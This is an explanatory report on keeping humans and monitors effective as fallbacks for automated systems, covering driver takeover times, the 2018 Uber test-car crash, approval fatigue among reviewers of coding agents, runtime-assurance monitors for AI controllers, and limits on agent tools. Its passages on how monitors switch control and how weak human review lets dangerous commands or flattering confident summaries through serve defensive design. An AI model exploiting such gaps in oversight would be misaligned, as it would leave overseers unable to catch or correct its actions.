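The means make takeovers look safer than they are because the times are skewed, with most drivers fairly quick and a few very slow. Liang and colleagues therefore caution against setting the warning time from an average. If the older readers' times follow a lognormal distribution (a common skewed shape), a warning equal to their mean of 4.33 seconds would be too short for about 42% of them. Even the ten seconds allowed in the earlier motorway example would be too short for about one in 80. A symmetrical bell curve with the same mean and standard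 deviation gives only about one in 1,000, so an engineer who ignores the skew would expect far fewer late takeovers.

Published ranges of takeover times can understate how long slow drivers take. One widely used collection of about 520 takeover times runs from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72. Each value is the mean for a group of drivers, according to *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), and all but one are 8.7 seconds or less. Individual drivers vary more. In a study by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing urgent was happening.

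More warning time generally helps, but only up to a point. Drivers who get very little time respond quickly and often badly, for example by overreacting, while those who get too much may treat the alert as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that the car should predict how long the individual driver will need and add a margin. They present this as a promising idea that needs more research.

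The danger can also continue after a driver's first input. Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 recordings of real drivers taking over from level 2 systems for *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. In 2,031 of the cases they analysed, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (how long until the cars would hit if neither changed speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, it reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off, on average.

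The drivers didn't necessarily make things worse, since people tend to take over when a gap is closing, and brakes need time to work. But a manufacturer that stops timing a takeover when the driver first touches the pedal will underestimate the time needed. The recordings also include only drivers who took over, so they can't show how often drivers should have taken over but didn't.

### The supervisor in Uber's test car

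On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows in unusual detail how much the design depended on that operator.

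The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Its engineers hadn't allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software calculated that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in such cases, because many alarms were false and the operator could take over if the danger was real. Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving.

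The operator was streaming a television show on a phone. A camera in the car recorded the operator looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. The last glance began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. The operator started to steer away 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. Such a driver would probably have avoided the crash or reduced the impact. The drivers in the table above needed about that long to respond after an alert. Many distracted drivers would have been too late even with an alert at the start of that window, so the design could work only if the operator was already watching.

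About 19 minutes earlier, the software had warned the operator that it was disengaging, and the operator took the wheel three seconds later. Just before the crash, the car's display showed no alert. This operator would have done well on a test of how quickly operators respond to alerts, but such a test doesn't measure whether they notice, without an alert, that the software has missed something.

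The crash seems to reflect more than one employee's misconduct, although the NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. Uber had little reason to think that the operator was unusual. The operator had completed three weeks of training, driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received a performance award for the previous quarter. Bainbridge's half-hour limit doesn't explain the lapse either, because the longest glance away, 26.5 seconds, came on the first lap of the route, more than 23 minutes before the crash.

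Other research suggests that attention varies a lot between settings. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on partly automated cars as mixed, with some studies reporting that drivers glanced away from the road much more often. A 2014 review, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving*, found that automation makes drivers less aware of the situation when they are busy with something else.

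Uber could have measured the problem itself with the cameras it had pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the videos. Five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one, who then had to log events on a tablet as well as watch the road. The NTSB listed Uber's poor oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes.

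When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car and installed cameras that warned the operator and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the braking system avoided hitting the woman in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB asked the federal road safety agency to require safety reports from companies testing automated cars, and to check that their plans include adequate monitoring of operators.

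SAE's definition of level 4 includes no role for a supervisor, and the NTSB describes Uber's software as intended for level 4. The level planned for the finished product was therefore no help in designing the supervisor's job, on which the prototype's safety depended.

### How people supervise AI agents

A software agent may ask for approval dozens of times an hour, so researchers have far more human decisions to study than they get from rare crashes. Much of the recent data comes from Anthropic, whose Claude Code writes and runs software on a programmer's computer. For most of the period discussed below, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default.

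People give an agent more freedom as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, typically about 45 seconds. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching for trouble.

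That may be right, but the reasons people gave the agent for interrupting it were mostly about usefulness. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and the next was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is specifically about a dangerous action, though some of the corrections may have prevented one. The study also can't show whether people learned to supervise better, because users who reach 750 sessions may have been different from the start, and Claude classified the interruptions.

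Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave a much less flattering picture of the same product's users, reporting that they approve 97% of requests to run a command. This figure alone proves little, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of the commands were fine.

In an experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research company, to do coding work with the agent. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command.

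In the barrier formula, d is then 0.136. These reviewers would let through 86 of every 100 dangerous commands, while a team that had assumed they would stop 90% would expect ten to get through. Removing the reviewers would raise the number to 100, an increase of only about 16%. The approval step would put the system at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but its risk would be close to that of a level 7 system.

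Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests after approving many in a row. But testers who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start, which could explain some of the drop. Fatigue can't be the main problem, since most testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

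There are reasons to expect real users to do better. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check. But the same publication contains signs that real users avoid reviewing too. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests, and nearly half of command-line users had written rules that let the agent run almost anything without asking.

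Human involvement also seems to decline as tasks become more complex. In a February study of actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, Anthropic found that a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

### Does supervising make people worse at it?

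Designers may be partly to blame for weak reviewing. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to software agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. (Mitchell and Ghosh were also among the researchers who argued in 2025 against building fully autonomous agents.) They point out that users have to pursue their own goals while checking the agent's plan, its choice of tools and the possible side effects of each step. The agent produces this information faster than anyone can read it and scatters it across logs and messages. Companies tell users to double-check the work but give them few ways to do so.

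More broadly, they claim that overseeing agents weakens the abilities it requires. They cite studies reporting that people who use AI heavily lose skills, think less critically and become less vigilant. Experienced programmers, for instance, came to trust that an agent would follow its plan and to assume that code was correct if it passed its tests.

This is plausible, but it combines two effects with different evidence behind them. Anthropic's experiment is about attention within a single session, which might recover after a night's sleep. Loss of skill would take months or years, and Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of it without saying how many more errors people miss as a result. One study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI model, but that does not show that they would overlook a dangerous command. There may not be much evidence to cite yet. Research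 on human oversight has mostly dealt with conventional AI, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of how programmers supervise agents.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor reviewing could make later agents harder to review. Developers often train models on human feedback, such as whether users approved an output. Tired users tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim. If developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour such summaries, and the next group of users will have less information for judging an agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and don't demonstrate it in a real product.

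People may adapt to overseeing agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues respond that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, whereas people using an agent must authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. They add that agents are changing too quickly for habits to catch up. But experienced users interrupt agents more often, which is some evidence of adaptation, so the possibility deserves more weight than Mitchell and colleagues give it. The evidence is limited because no one knows how many harmful actions those interruptions stopped.

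Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the argument that better explanations and logs would solve the problem, but they note that people rarely read explanations closely and that a convincing one can increase misplaced trust. Better logs also don't help a reviewer who has been approving requests all afternoon.

### What helps people intervene

Better alerts shorten takeover times modestly. In one of the experiments that Liang and colleagues collected, drivers watching a video took control an average of 2.42 seconds after a visual alert and 1.88 seconds after one with vibration. For drivers on the phone, the averages were 2.56 and 2.15 seconds. The improvements are about 0.6 and 0.4 of a standard deviation, and at 110 km/h they mean the car travels roughly 17 and 13 metres less before the driver takes control. Adding a sound gave no further benefit. An alert helps only if the system detects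 that something is wrong, so a better one would have done little for the woman in Tempe unless Uber's software had detected the danger sooner.

People may also review better when the question is worth their attention. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual commands. Part of the difference must be because people can dislike a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety, but it still suggests that they read plans. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then present all the changes together.

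Mitchell and colleagues list many other measures, including asking reviewers to write down their own view before they see the agent's, rotating them between tasks and giving them regular practice without AI. Bainbridge had earlier suggested that operators control the plant by hand briefly in every shift, or use a simulator if that was impossible. Mitchell and colleagues give no effect sizes, so a team can't tell from their list which measure to try first. Anthropic's experiment puts a rough limit on how much breaks, another of the measures, could help. Breaks might keep reviewers as alert as they were at the start of a session, but reviewers caught only 17% of the dangerous commands at that point.

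Some of these measures have drawbacks. Early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too much on AI. Tracking how long each reviewer spends on a request could reveal fatigue, but it is also workplace surveillance, and a manager could use the data to judge performance. Checking can also make results worse. Bainbridge mentions a study in which a computer aid reduced performance because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

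Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often just to keep operators awake, because the operators would stop trusting it. The two positions are compatible if the planted errors are rare and reviewers know that some exist, although knowing this may make them more careful than usual.

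Planting errors lets the team measure d directly. If reviewers catch 60 out of 100 planted errors, the team can be fairly confident that they catch between 50% and 70% of errors of that kind. The team can repeat the test after six months to see whether the reviewers are getting worse, which would provide some of the missing evidence on skill loss.

Some processes can go wrong within a few seconds and without warning, too fast for a person to intervene. Bainbridge thought the response to such failures had to be automatic, whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant.

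## How the grade changes the architecture of vehicles, aircraft and plants

When a process can fail faster than a person can respond, engineers have to build the response into the machine. The choice of fallback therefore determines much of what the design must include. If a person is the fallback, the system needs to check that the person is paying attention, warn them early, and have a procedure for handing over control. If the system is its own fallback, it needs backup sensing, power, braking and steering, and a way to reach a safe stop after one of them fails.

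### The fallback in cars

| SAE level | Who is the fallback | What the design has to include |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A driver who is already watching the road | A check that the driver is watching, and controls that let the driver override at once |
| 3 | A person who may be doing something else | A check that the person could take over, an early alert, a handover procedure, and in practice an automatic stop if nobody responds |
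| 4 | The system | Backups for everything the car needs to stop safely, and a way to find a safe place to stop |

At level 2, the driver can serve as the backup. If the steering computer fails, the driver steers, and if the power assistance for the brakes fails, the driver presses the pedal harder. One computer and one set of sensors may therefore be enough, provided the driver is watching. Under a separate United Nations regulation, No. 171, these systems support the driver but never take over responsibility.

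At level 3, the car has to keep driving while it waits for a person to respond. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) details the requirements for systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation came into force in January 2021 (United Nations, 2020) with a top speed of 60 km/h, which the 2023 text raises to 130 km/h.

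The car must monitor the driver constantly. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt, the car must start a handover. It also looks for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it hasn't found at least two of these signs in the last 30 seconds, it warns the driver and starts a handover no more than 15 seconds later.

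| Time since the handover alert began | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Gives a visual signal with a sound or vibration, switches off films and other entertainment on its own screens, and keeps driving |
| By 4 seconds | Strengthens the warning, which must now include vibration |
| From 10 seconds | Begins to stop by itself, with its hazard lights on, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s² |
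| At a standstill | Switches the system off until the driver restarts the car |

If the driver responds to the alert by taking hold of the wheel, the car must confirm that they are attentive before completing the handover, for example by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. After the handover, the car must not switch to a lesser mode that still steers or controls the speed, which could leave the driver unsure who is driving. It must also record the time and reason for each alert, so investigators can later work out who was in control.

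The takeover times in the previous section suggest that ten seconds will be too short for some drivers. Regulation 157 therefore requires the car to stop itself if the driver doesn't take over. Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous, so a car that uses the system above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the stop, for instance to reach the hard shoulder. This requires sensors covering the sides and rear as well as the front. China's new mandatory standard, which applies to new models from July 2027, also requires a level 3 car to stop itself if the person fails to take over, according to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs.

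A level 3 car built to these rules already has much of what a level 4 car needs. The two differ most after a severe failure, such as the loss of the brakes or the power supply. Regulation 157 allows a level 3 car to fall short of some requirements after such a failure, though the car must still aim to hand over safely to the driver. A level 4 car may have nobody in the driver's seat, so the parts that still work have to stop it.

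The backup parts need to work only until the car has stopped, but they must not share a weakness with the parts they replace. Suppose a braking system fails once in 100,000 hours, and the car can stop within a minute of any failure. An equally reliable, independent backup has about a 1 in 6 million chance of failing during that minute. But if 1% of brake failures come from a battery that both systems use, the backup will also fail about once in every 100 times the car needs it, so a second battery would improve safety far more than a more reliable backup brake.

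A car supported by remote staff still needs these backups, because it can lose its connection in a tunnel. In October 2026, the UK asked other regulators to consider new requirements for what a car should do when expected remote support doesn't arrive, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### The new UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum approved rules for automated driving in general, including cars with no driver. The rules divide driving features into ADSF-1, which need a person who can take over, and ADSF-2, which do not, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the car security company AUTOCRYPT. If the person needed for an ADSF-1 feature is unavailable or doesn't respond, the car has to bring itself to a safe and controlled state.

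The rules set a safety standard without prescribing particular technologies. Manufacturers must show that the car drives at least as safely as a competent human driver, and must keep monitoring its performance after they sell it, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forum also amended about 90 older regulations to cover automated vehicles, including those without traditional driver controls. A manufacturer that chooses level 4 may therefore be able to leave out the steering wheel, which a level 3 car must keep.

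These rules are at different stages. UN News expected the main regulation, No. 185, to take effect in about a month, but the official notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object, so it was not yet in force in early December. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that the forum also adopted a parallel global regulation for countries such as the United States, which each country must bring into its own rules. The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

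Regulators are still arguing about the handover. In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group proposed that the car reduce its control gradually as the person takes over, and take control back if the person is driving unsafely. They also asked for the car's entertainment to switch off at the start of a handover, which Regulation 157 already requires. They said the new text doesn't clearly define when a handover begins, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and manufacturers can't design to a time limit without knowing when it starts.

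The requirements for a safe stop are also unsettled. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), an April proposal, asks for guidance stating that both kinds of feature must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules. Under that reading, a manufacturer couldn't use the presence of a person in the car to justify a worse stopping place.

### How much warning a person needs

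The choice of fallback also determines how far ahead a car has to see. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry and can brake at 5 m/s². The distance it needs is the distance it covers before braking starts plus the braking distance:

warning distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs 20² ÷ (2 × 5), or 40 m, to stop. If it brakes automatically after half a second, it travels another 10 m first, so it has to recognise a stationary lorry from 50 m away. If a car with the same brakes alerts a person who takes six seconds to take over and brake, it travels 120 m first, so it has to recognise the lorry from 160 m away.

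Regulation 157 sets minimum distances at which the sensors must recognise an object, based on the same braking rate. From 70 km/h upwards, these distances are within 3 m of the formula's result for a half-second reaction.

| Speed | Automatic braking after 0.5 seconds | Minimum under Regulation 157 | Human takeover after 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 km/h | 50 m | 52 m | 160 m |
| 100 km/h | 91 m | 90 m | 244 m |
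| 130 km/h | 148 m | 150 m | 347 m |

A designer can also start from the sensor and work out a safe speed. With a reliable sensor range of 100 m, a car that brakes automatically can travel at about 105 km/h, while one that has to wait six seconds for a person can travel at only about 49 km/h. The manufacturer of the second car would have to buy a better sensor, limit the system to traffic jams, or let the car brake by itself.

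Regulation 157 uses the last option. The car must stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane without help. At 130 km/h, a car that first detects roadworks from 150 m away will reach them in about four seconds unless it slows down, so it can't simply sound the alert and wait for the driver.

The car has more time when an event is expected, such as its motorway exit. It must alert the driver early enough that it can still stop before the exit if the driver does nothing. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 m during the ten seconds it waits for the driver. Braking at 4 m/s² takes another 163 m, so the alert has to begin more than half a kilometre before the exit. A sensor with only the minimum required range can't detect the exit from that distance, so the car needs a map or some other source for the exit's location.

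These figures assume good grip. A car can't always brake at 5 m/s² on a slippery road, so the regulation requires the system to lower its maximum speed to suit the conditions. If the car in the first example could brake at only 2.5 m/s², its braking distance would double to 80 m, and even with automatic braking it would need 90 m of warning.

### Runtime assurance

A level 3 car that gives up on its driver switches from a complicated task, driving in traffic, to a simpler one, stopping. Engineers use the same principle to limit other complex controllers. They call it runtime assurance because the checks take place while the system is running. It works in four steps:

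1. An advanced controller, such as an AI model, proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts whether the system would remain safe if it carried out the command.
3. If so, the monitor lets the command through.
4. If not, the monitor switches control to a simpler controller that engineers understand well and have tested thoroughly.

The difficult part is the rule for switching. The monitor can't wait until the system reaches its safety limit, because the trusted controller needs time to act. It has to switch while the trusted controller can still keep the system within the limit:

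switching point = limit − fastest rise × (time between checks + time to recover)

Suppose the power company's AI controls a reactor whose power must stay at or below 100%. The AI can raise power by at most 0.1 percentage points a second, the monitor checks once a second, and the trusted controller needs up to nine seconds to halt a rise. Power could therefore climb by 1 point in those ten seconds, so the monitor has to switch to the trusted controller at 99%.

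If an operator replaces the trusted controller and needs three minutes to check the instruments and act, power could rise by about 18 points in that time, so the operator would have to take over at about 82%. The company could keep the plant below that level and lose the income, make the AI change power more slowly, or pay for the trusted controller. If the AI only gives advice, the company needs none of these measures, because power doesn't change until the operator acts.

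The design also needs a rule for returning control to the AI. If the monitor returned control as soon as power fell below 99%, the two controllers might alternate every few seconds. The company could make the monitor wait until power has stayed below 97% for ten minutes, or require an operator's approval. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC also advise developers to consider when and how an AI should regain control after a person has intervened.

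Runtime assurance lets a team use an AI model without proving that every output is safe. The team still has to prove that the monitor, the switch and the trusted controller work, along with the sensors they rely on. This is usually easier because each of them does less than the model. EASA lists monitoring the output and recovering with a traditional backup system as one way to reduce the risk from AI that developers can't fully explain. Google's data centre controls worked similarly, returning to a neutral state after a breach of the safety constraints.

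A safety monitor has to be able to measure danger. A reactor's monitor can compare power with a fixed limit, but a car's monitor has to recognise a pedestrian before it can detect that the car is about to hit one. Uber's software never identified the woman in Tempe as a pedestrian, and a monitor that relied on the same software could have missed her too. A monitor with its own radar and a simple rule, such as braking for any large object in the car's path, would have been more likely to brake for her, though it would also brake for some harmless objects.

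False alarms can undermine a monitor even if each check is unlikely to produce one. A monitor that checks once a second makes 86,400 checks a day, so a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would cause an unnecessary switch on most days. Operators might then be tempted to turn the monitor off. Uber had delayed its car's hard braking because of false alarms.

The system also needs a safe fallback. A car can stop and a reactor can shut down, though a reactor still needs cooling afterwards. An aircraft has to keep flying until it can land, so its trusted controller may need to be complex enough to find a runway and land there.

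### What nuclear regulators advise

Engineers usually justify a nuclear safety system by calculating how often it will fail, based on the failure rates of its parts, and comparing the result with a target. Since CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC know of no way to do this for an AI component, they conclude that a plant's safety may have to come from the architecture around the AI.

Suppose a conventional device blocks all but one in 10,000 unsafe commands. Even if every command from the AI were unsafe, only one in 10,000 would reach the reactor, so the engineers can calculate a limit on the risk without knowing the AI's error rate. An AI that bad would still be unacceptable, because at one command a second, an unsafe command would reach the reactor about every three hours. The device makes the AI's error rate less important, but the plant still needs a model that rarely issues unsafe commands.

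The regulators advise designers to first decide which data the AI receives, which equipment it can influence, and what happens when it produces an error, so that the AI can't accidentally trigger an unsafe action. If the control-room AI acts as a controller, each command to the rods should pass through a conventional device that enforces limits.

Those limits need to cover the total change over a period as well as each step. If a device only limits the AI to raising power by 1 point at a time, ten commands in a row could still raise it by 10 points. The limits may also have to vary with the state of the reactor, because a change that is safe at full power might not be safe during start-up. The regulators suggest limiting inputs too. For example, a device could stop the AI from acting on readings outside the range of its training data.

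Isolation keeps a fault in the AI from spreading to the equipment that protects the plant. If the AI and the reactor protection system shared a computer, a crash could disable both. The regulators recommend diverse, redundant and isolated systems, which the nuclear industry already uses.

They also advise monitoring both the AI and the plant. Monitoring the AI means tracking its accuracy and error rate and looking for signs that someone is trying to manipulate it. Monitoring the plant can reveal mistakes that don't show up in the AI's figures. Strict boundaries make both jobs easier, since an AI that can affect only one pump gives engineers less to monitor than one that can affect the whole cooling system.

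Finally, the regulators suggest dividing a large AI system into modules with separate functions. If one module reads the instruments and another recommends a change in power, engineers can tell which one caused a bad recommendation. They can also keep a fault in one module from affecting the rest. But a module that works in one place may not work in another. The regulators' example is a fire detector trained for an auxiliary building that engineers then want to use in a room with safety equipment, where conditions may be different.

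Some carmakers are instead moving towards a single model that does everything from recognising objects to choosing a manoeuvre. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan told other regulators in October 2026 that such models can respond flexibly and depend less on detailed maps, but that investigators may struggle to reproduce a failure or find its cause. A nuclear plant has less to gain from this flexibility because its equipment and layout rarely change.

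The regulators also advise keeping the technology as simple as possible, which may mean not using AI. They warn that in some applications failure may be so serious that a company would find AI very hard to justify, and that in others conventional equipment may be unable to prevent the harm.

#### Can engineers now quantify AI failures?

The regulators said in September 2024 that no method could do this, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Their statement was also too broad, because a team can estimate an AI's error rate under particular conditions by testing it, as the hospital could with its prescription drafts.

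It is harder to show that the estimate applies to the plant. A reactor's safety equipment matters most in rare emergencies, for which there is little real data, so nobody can be sure that the tests represent them. The regulators add that some AI systems change in service, which can quickly make earlier results obsolete. They believe that testing alone cannot provide significant assurance about most AI systems.

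More capable models don't remove these problems, because errors can become rarer without becoming easier to predict. Japan's concerns about driving models suggest that regulators in another industry still faced similar difficulties in late 2026. If a supplier offers a failure probability, a plant owner should therefore ask which conditions it covers and whether it still applies after an update. Unless the answers are convincing, the regulators' advice to rely on the architecture remains sound.

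### Autonomy and criticality in aviation

EASA's autonomy grade affects which questions a developer must answer, and its criticality grade, which reflects how serious a failure would be, affects how thorough the evidence has to be. At autonomy level 2, for example, the pilot and the AI work as a team, so the developer has to address how they share information and authority. EASA scales its information security requirements separately.

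For aircraft systems, engineers express criticality as a development assurance level.

| Assurance level | Worst credible effect of a failure |
|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to some of the people on board |
| C | Major, such as a significant increase in the crew's workload |
| D | Minor, such as a slight increase in workload |
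| E | No effect on safety |

In Issue 02 of its concept paper, EASA expects at first to exclude machine learning from components at levels A and B, and from the corresponding levels of air traffic software. It intends to reconsider this limit as it gains experience.

Testing alone can't show that a system meets the usual target at level A, which is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 340 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. For conventional software, engineers instead rely on a controlled development process in which they trace each requirement to the code that implements it. A neural network has no lines of code that correspond to "recognise a runway". EASA therefore asks for what it calls learning assurance, which includes evidence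 about the data and the training process.

A system with little autonomy can still fall within the excluded group. One of EASA's examples uses a camera to guide a landing. If such a tool only advises the pilot, its autonomy level is 1B, but its assurance level could be A because a wrong position in fog could lead the pilot to fly into the ground. The cockpit tool that tunes the radio has a higher autonomy level, 2A, but a wrong frequency might have only a minor effect because the pilot soon notices that nobody is answering. EASA could therefore accept machine learning in the radio tool but exclude it from the landing guide.

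A developer might still use AI in the landing guide by giving the critical part of the job to conventional equipment. For example, a separate system could compare the camera-based position with radio signals from the airport and remove the guidance from the screen if the two disagree. The developer would have to convince EASA that this check is independent and that losing the guidance is much less dangerous than following a wrong position.

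Autonomy can change criticality, because the effect of a failure depends partly on who can correct it. EASA's proposed Issue 03 covers operations in which the user is remote or absent. If the radio tool chose a wrong frequency in an aircraft with no pilot, nobody on board would notice the silence, and the aircraft might miss an instruction to avoid another aircraft. A minor failure could then become catastrophic. The developer would need either a second way to receive the instruction or a tool that doesn't use machine learning.

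## How the grade changes the architecture of software agents

When a car or an aircraft loses its human fallback, engineers usually have to add equipment. Developers of software agents have the easier option of reducing what the agent can do. An agent that can only write drafts needs much less supervision than one that can make payments, and a developer can often switch between the two by changing the agent's tools.

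Safin and Balta base a design method on this option. They grade autonomy on the five levels of Feng and colleagues, which run from the user directing every step to the user only observing. They add five levels of agency, paraphrased here.

| Agency level | What the agent can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reason and write using only the text it receives | Summarises a letter that an official pastes in |
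| 2 | Use safe local tools that can't reach other systems | Checks a draft form for missing fields |
| 3 | Read external sources without changing them | Searches a database of court cases |
| 4 | Make external changes that are cheap to undo | Creates a case note that an official can still edit |
| 5 | Make external changes that are costly to undo | Submits a final filing or makes a payment |

Each level normally includes the abilities of the levels below it. Levels 4 and 5 differ in how hard an action is to undo, regardless of who approved it. A payment, for example, is at level 5 even if a manager authorises it.

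A new tool raises an agent's level only if it lets the agent achieve something new in its task. A second search engine might add nothing. Some tools can do more than their names suggest. A web browser, for example, can submit forms as well as read pages, which could move the agent from level 3 to level 4 or 5.

### Why more autonomy leaves room for less agency

Suppose an agent attempts ten wrong changes a day to a customer database, and each would take five hours to undo. If a reviewer stops nine of them, the company spends five hours a day on repairs. Without the reviewer, it spends 50. The company can bring that back down to five by limiting the agent to changes that take half an hour to undo. In the barrier model's terms, it has removed a barrier and compensated by making each error less harmful.

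The company could also make the agent more accurate, and Safin and Balta accept that a stronger model can safely have more autonomy with the same tools. For a given model, though, raising autonomy reduces the agency that is safe to grant. Data protection law and rules that require people to make certain decisions can narrow the choice further, however reliable the agent is.

Four kinds of agent illustrate the trade-off. One with little autonomy and little agency, such as a summariser whose user copies text in and out by hand, is safe but saves hardly any work. An agent that updates official records whenever an official tells it to has high agency and low autonomy. One that continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings for staff has high autonomy but low agency, because it can't alter the sources it reads. Safin and Balta consider these last two workable even under strict rules. The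 hardest to justify is an agent that completes a whole procurement by itself and writes to official records at every step.

Having an official trigger each update justifies high agency only if the official catches mistakes. If officials catch as few mistakes as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment, the agent's developers should choose its tools almost as if nobody were checking.

Safin and Balta draw the trade-off as curves that join equally workable designs. The curves are sketches without units, so a team can't use them to work out how much agency to remove when it raises autonomy by one level. The team has to estimate error rates for its own task and how serious the errors would be.

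### Six ways to move an agent

Safin and Balta describe six tactics for changing an agent's position. Three change its autonomy and three change its agency.

| Tactic | Effect | What triggers it | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Lowers autonomy | The work reaches a fixed step | The software that runs the workflow |
| Escalation | Lowers autonomy | The agent is unsure, or the case is out of scope | The workflow, using the agent's assessment |
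| Delegation to another agent | Raises autonomy | The work reaches a well-defined subtask | The workflow, which passes the subtask on |
| Tool provisioning | Raises or lowers agency | The team finds that the tools don't match the task | The set of tools the agent receives |
| Tool fencing | Lowers agency | The agent calls a tool | The tool's own checks |
| Write staging | Lowers agency | The agent tries to change an official record | A draft layer in front of the record |

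#### Checkpoints and escalation

A checkpoint should work even when the agent would not stop on its own. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a way to do this for agents that work by writing code. The system scans the code for sensitive tools, such as one that updates a database, and if it finds one, it pauses until someone approves. The system can also be set to approve automatically. If a team used that setting, its design documents would still show a checkpoint, but no person would be deciding whether to approve.

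Some agent actions don't need to wait for a person's approval. *Agentao* (2026) describes software that runs agents and sorts each tool call they propose into one of three outcomes: allow it, ask a person, or refuse it. Some safety checks run before the ordinary rules, so a user who has given the agent broad permissions doesn't accidentally override those checks.

Checkpoints fail when reviewers approve without reading or when the screen leaves out information they need. A reviewer who sees "update customer address" but not the customer's name can't tell if the agent has chosen the wrong customer.

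An agent might escalate a case because its confidence is below a threshold, because two documents contradict each other, or because nobody has authorised it to handle that type of case. The threshold can be set in ordinary code, but the confidence score usually comes from a model. An agent can fail to escalate mistakes it is confident about, and it can also escalate too often or too vaguely. A reviewer learns much less from "Please check this file" than from "The letter names two departments."

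#### Delegation to other agents

In delegation, a second agent takes over part of the work that a person used to do. This suits a subtask that is narrow enough for the second agent to do reliably and that the law doesn't require a person to do. But if the result is wrong, it may be hard to tell whether the second agent made the mistake or the first agent gave it bad instructions.

Zheng and colleagues describe how ExxonMobil uses several agents to repair gaps in drilling data. A supervising agent receives a request such as "find and fix data gaps." It directs one agent to find the gaps, another to look for the cause in the job logs, and then a third to start a repair job. Each of these three agents normally takes only three or four steps in a row, because language models become less reliable over longer chains. If every step had a 98% chance of being right and nothing corrected the errors,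 four steps would succeed 92% of the time and 20 steps only 67%.

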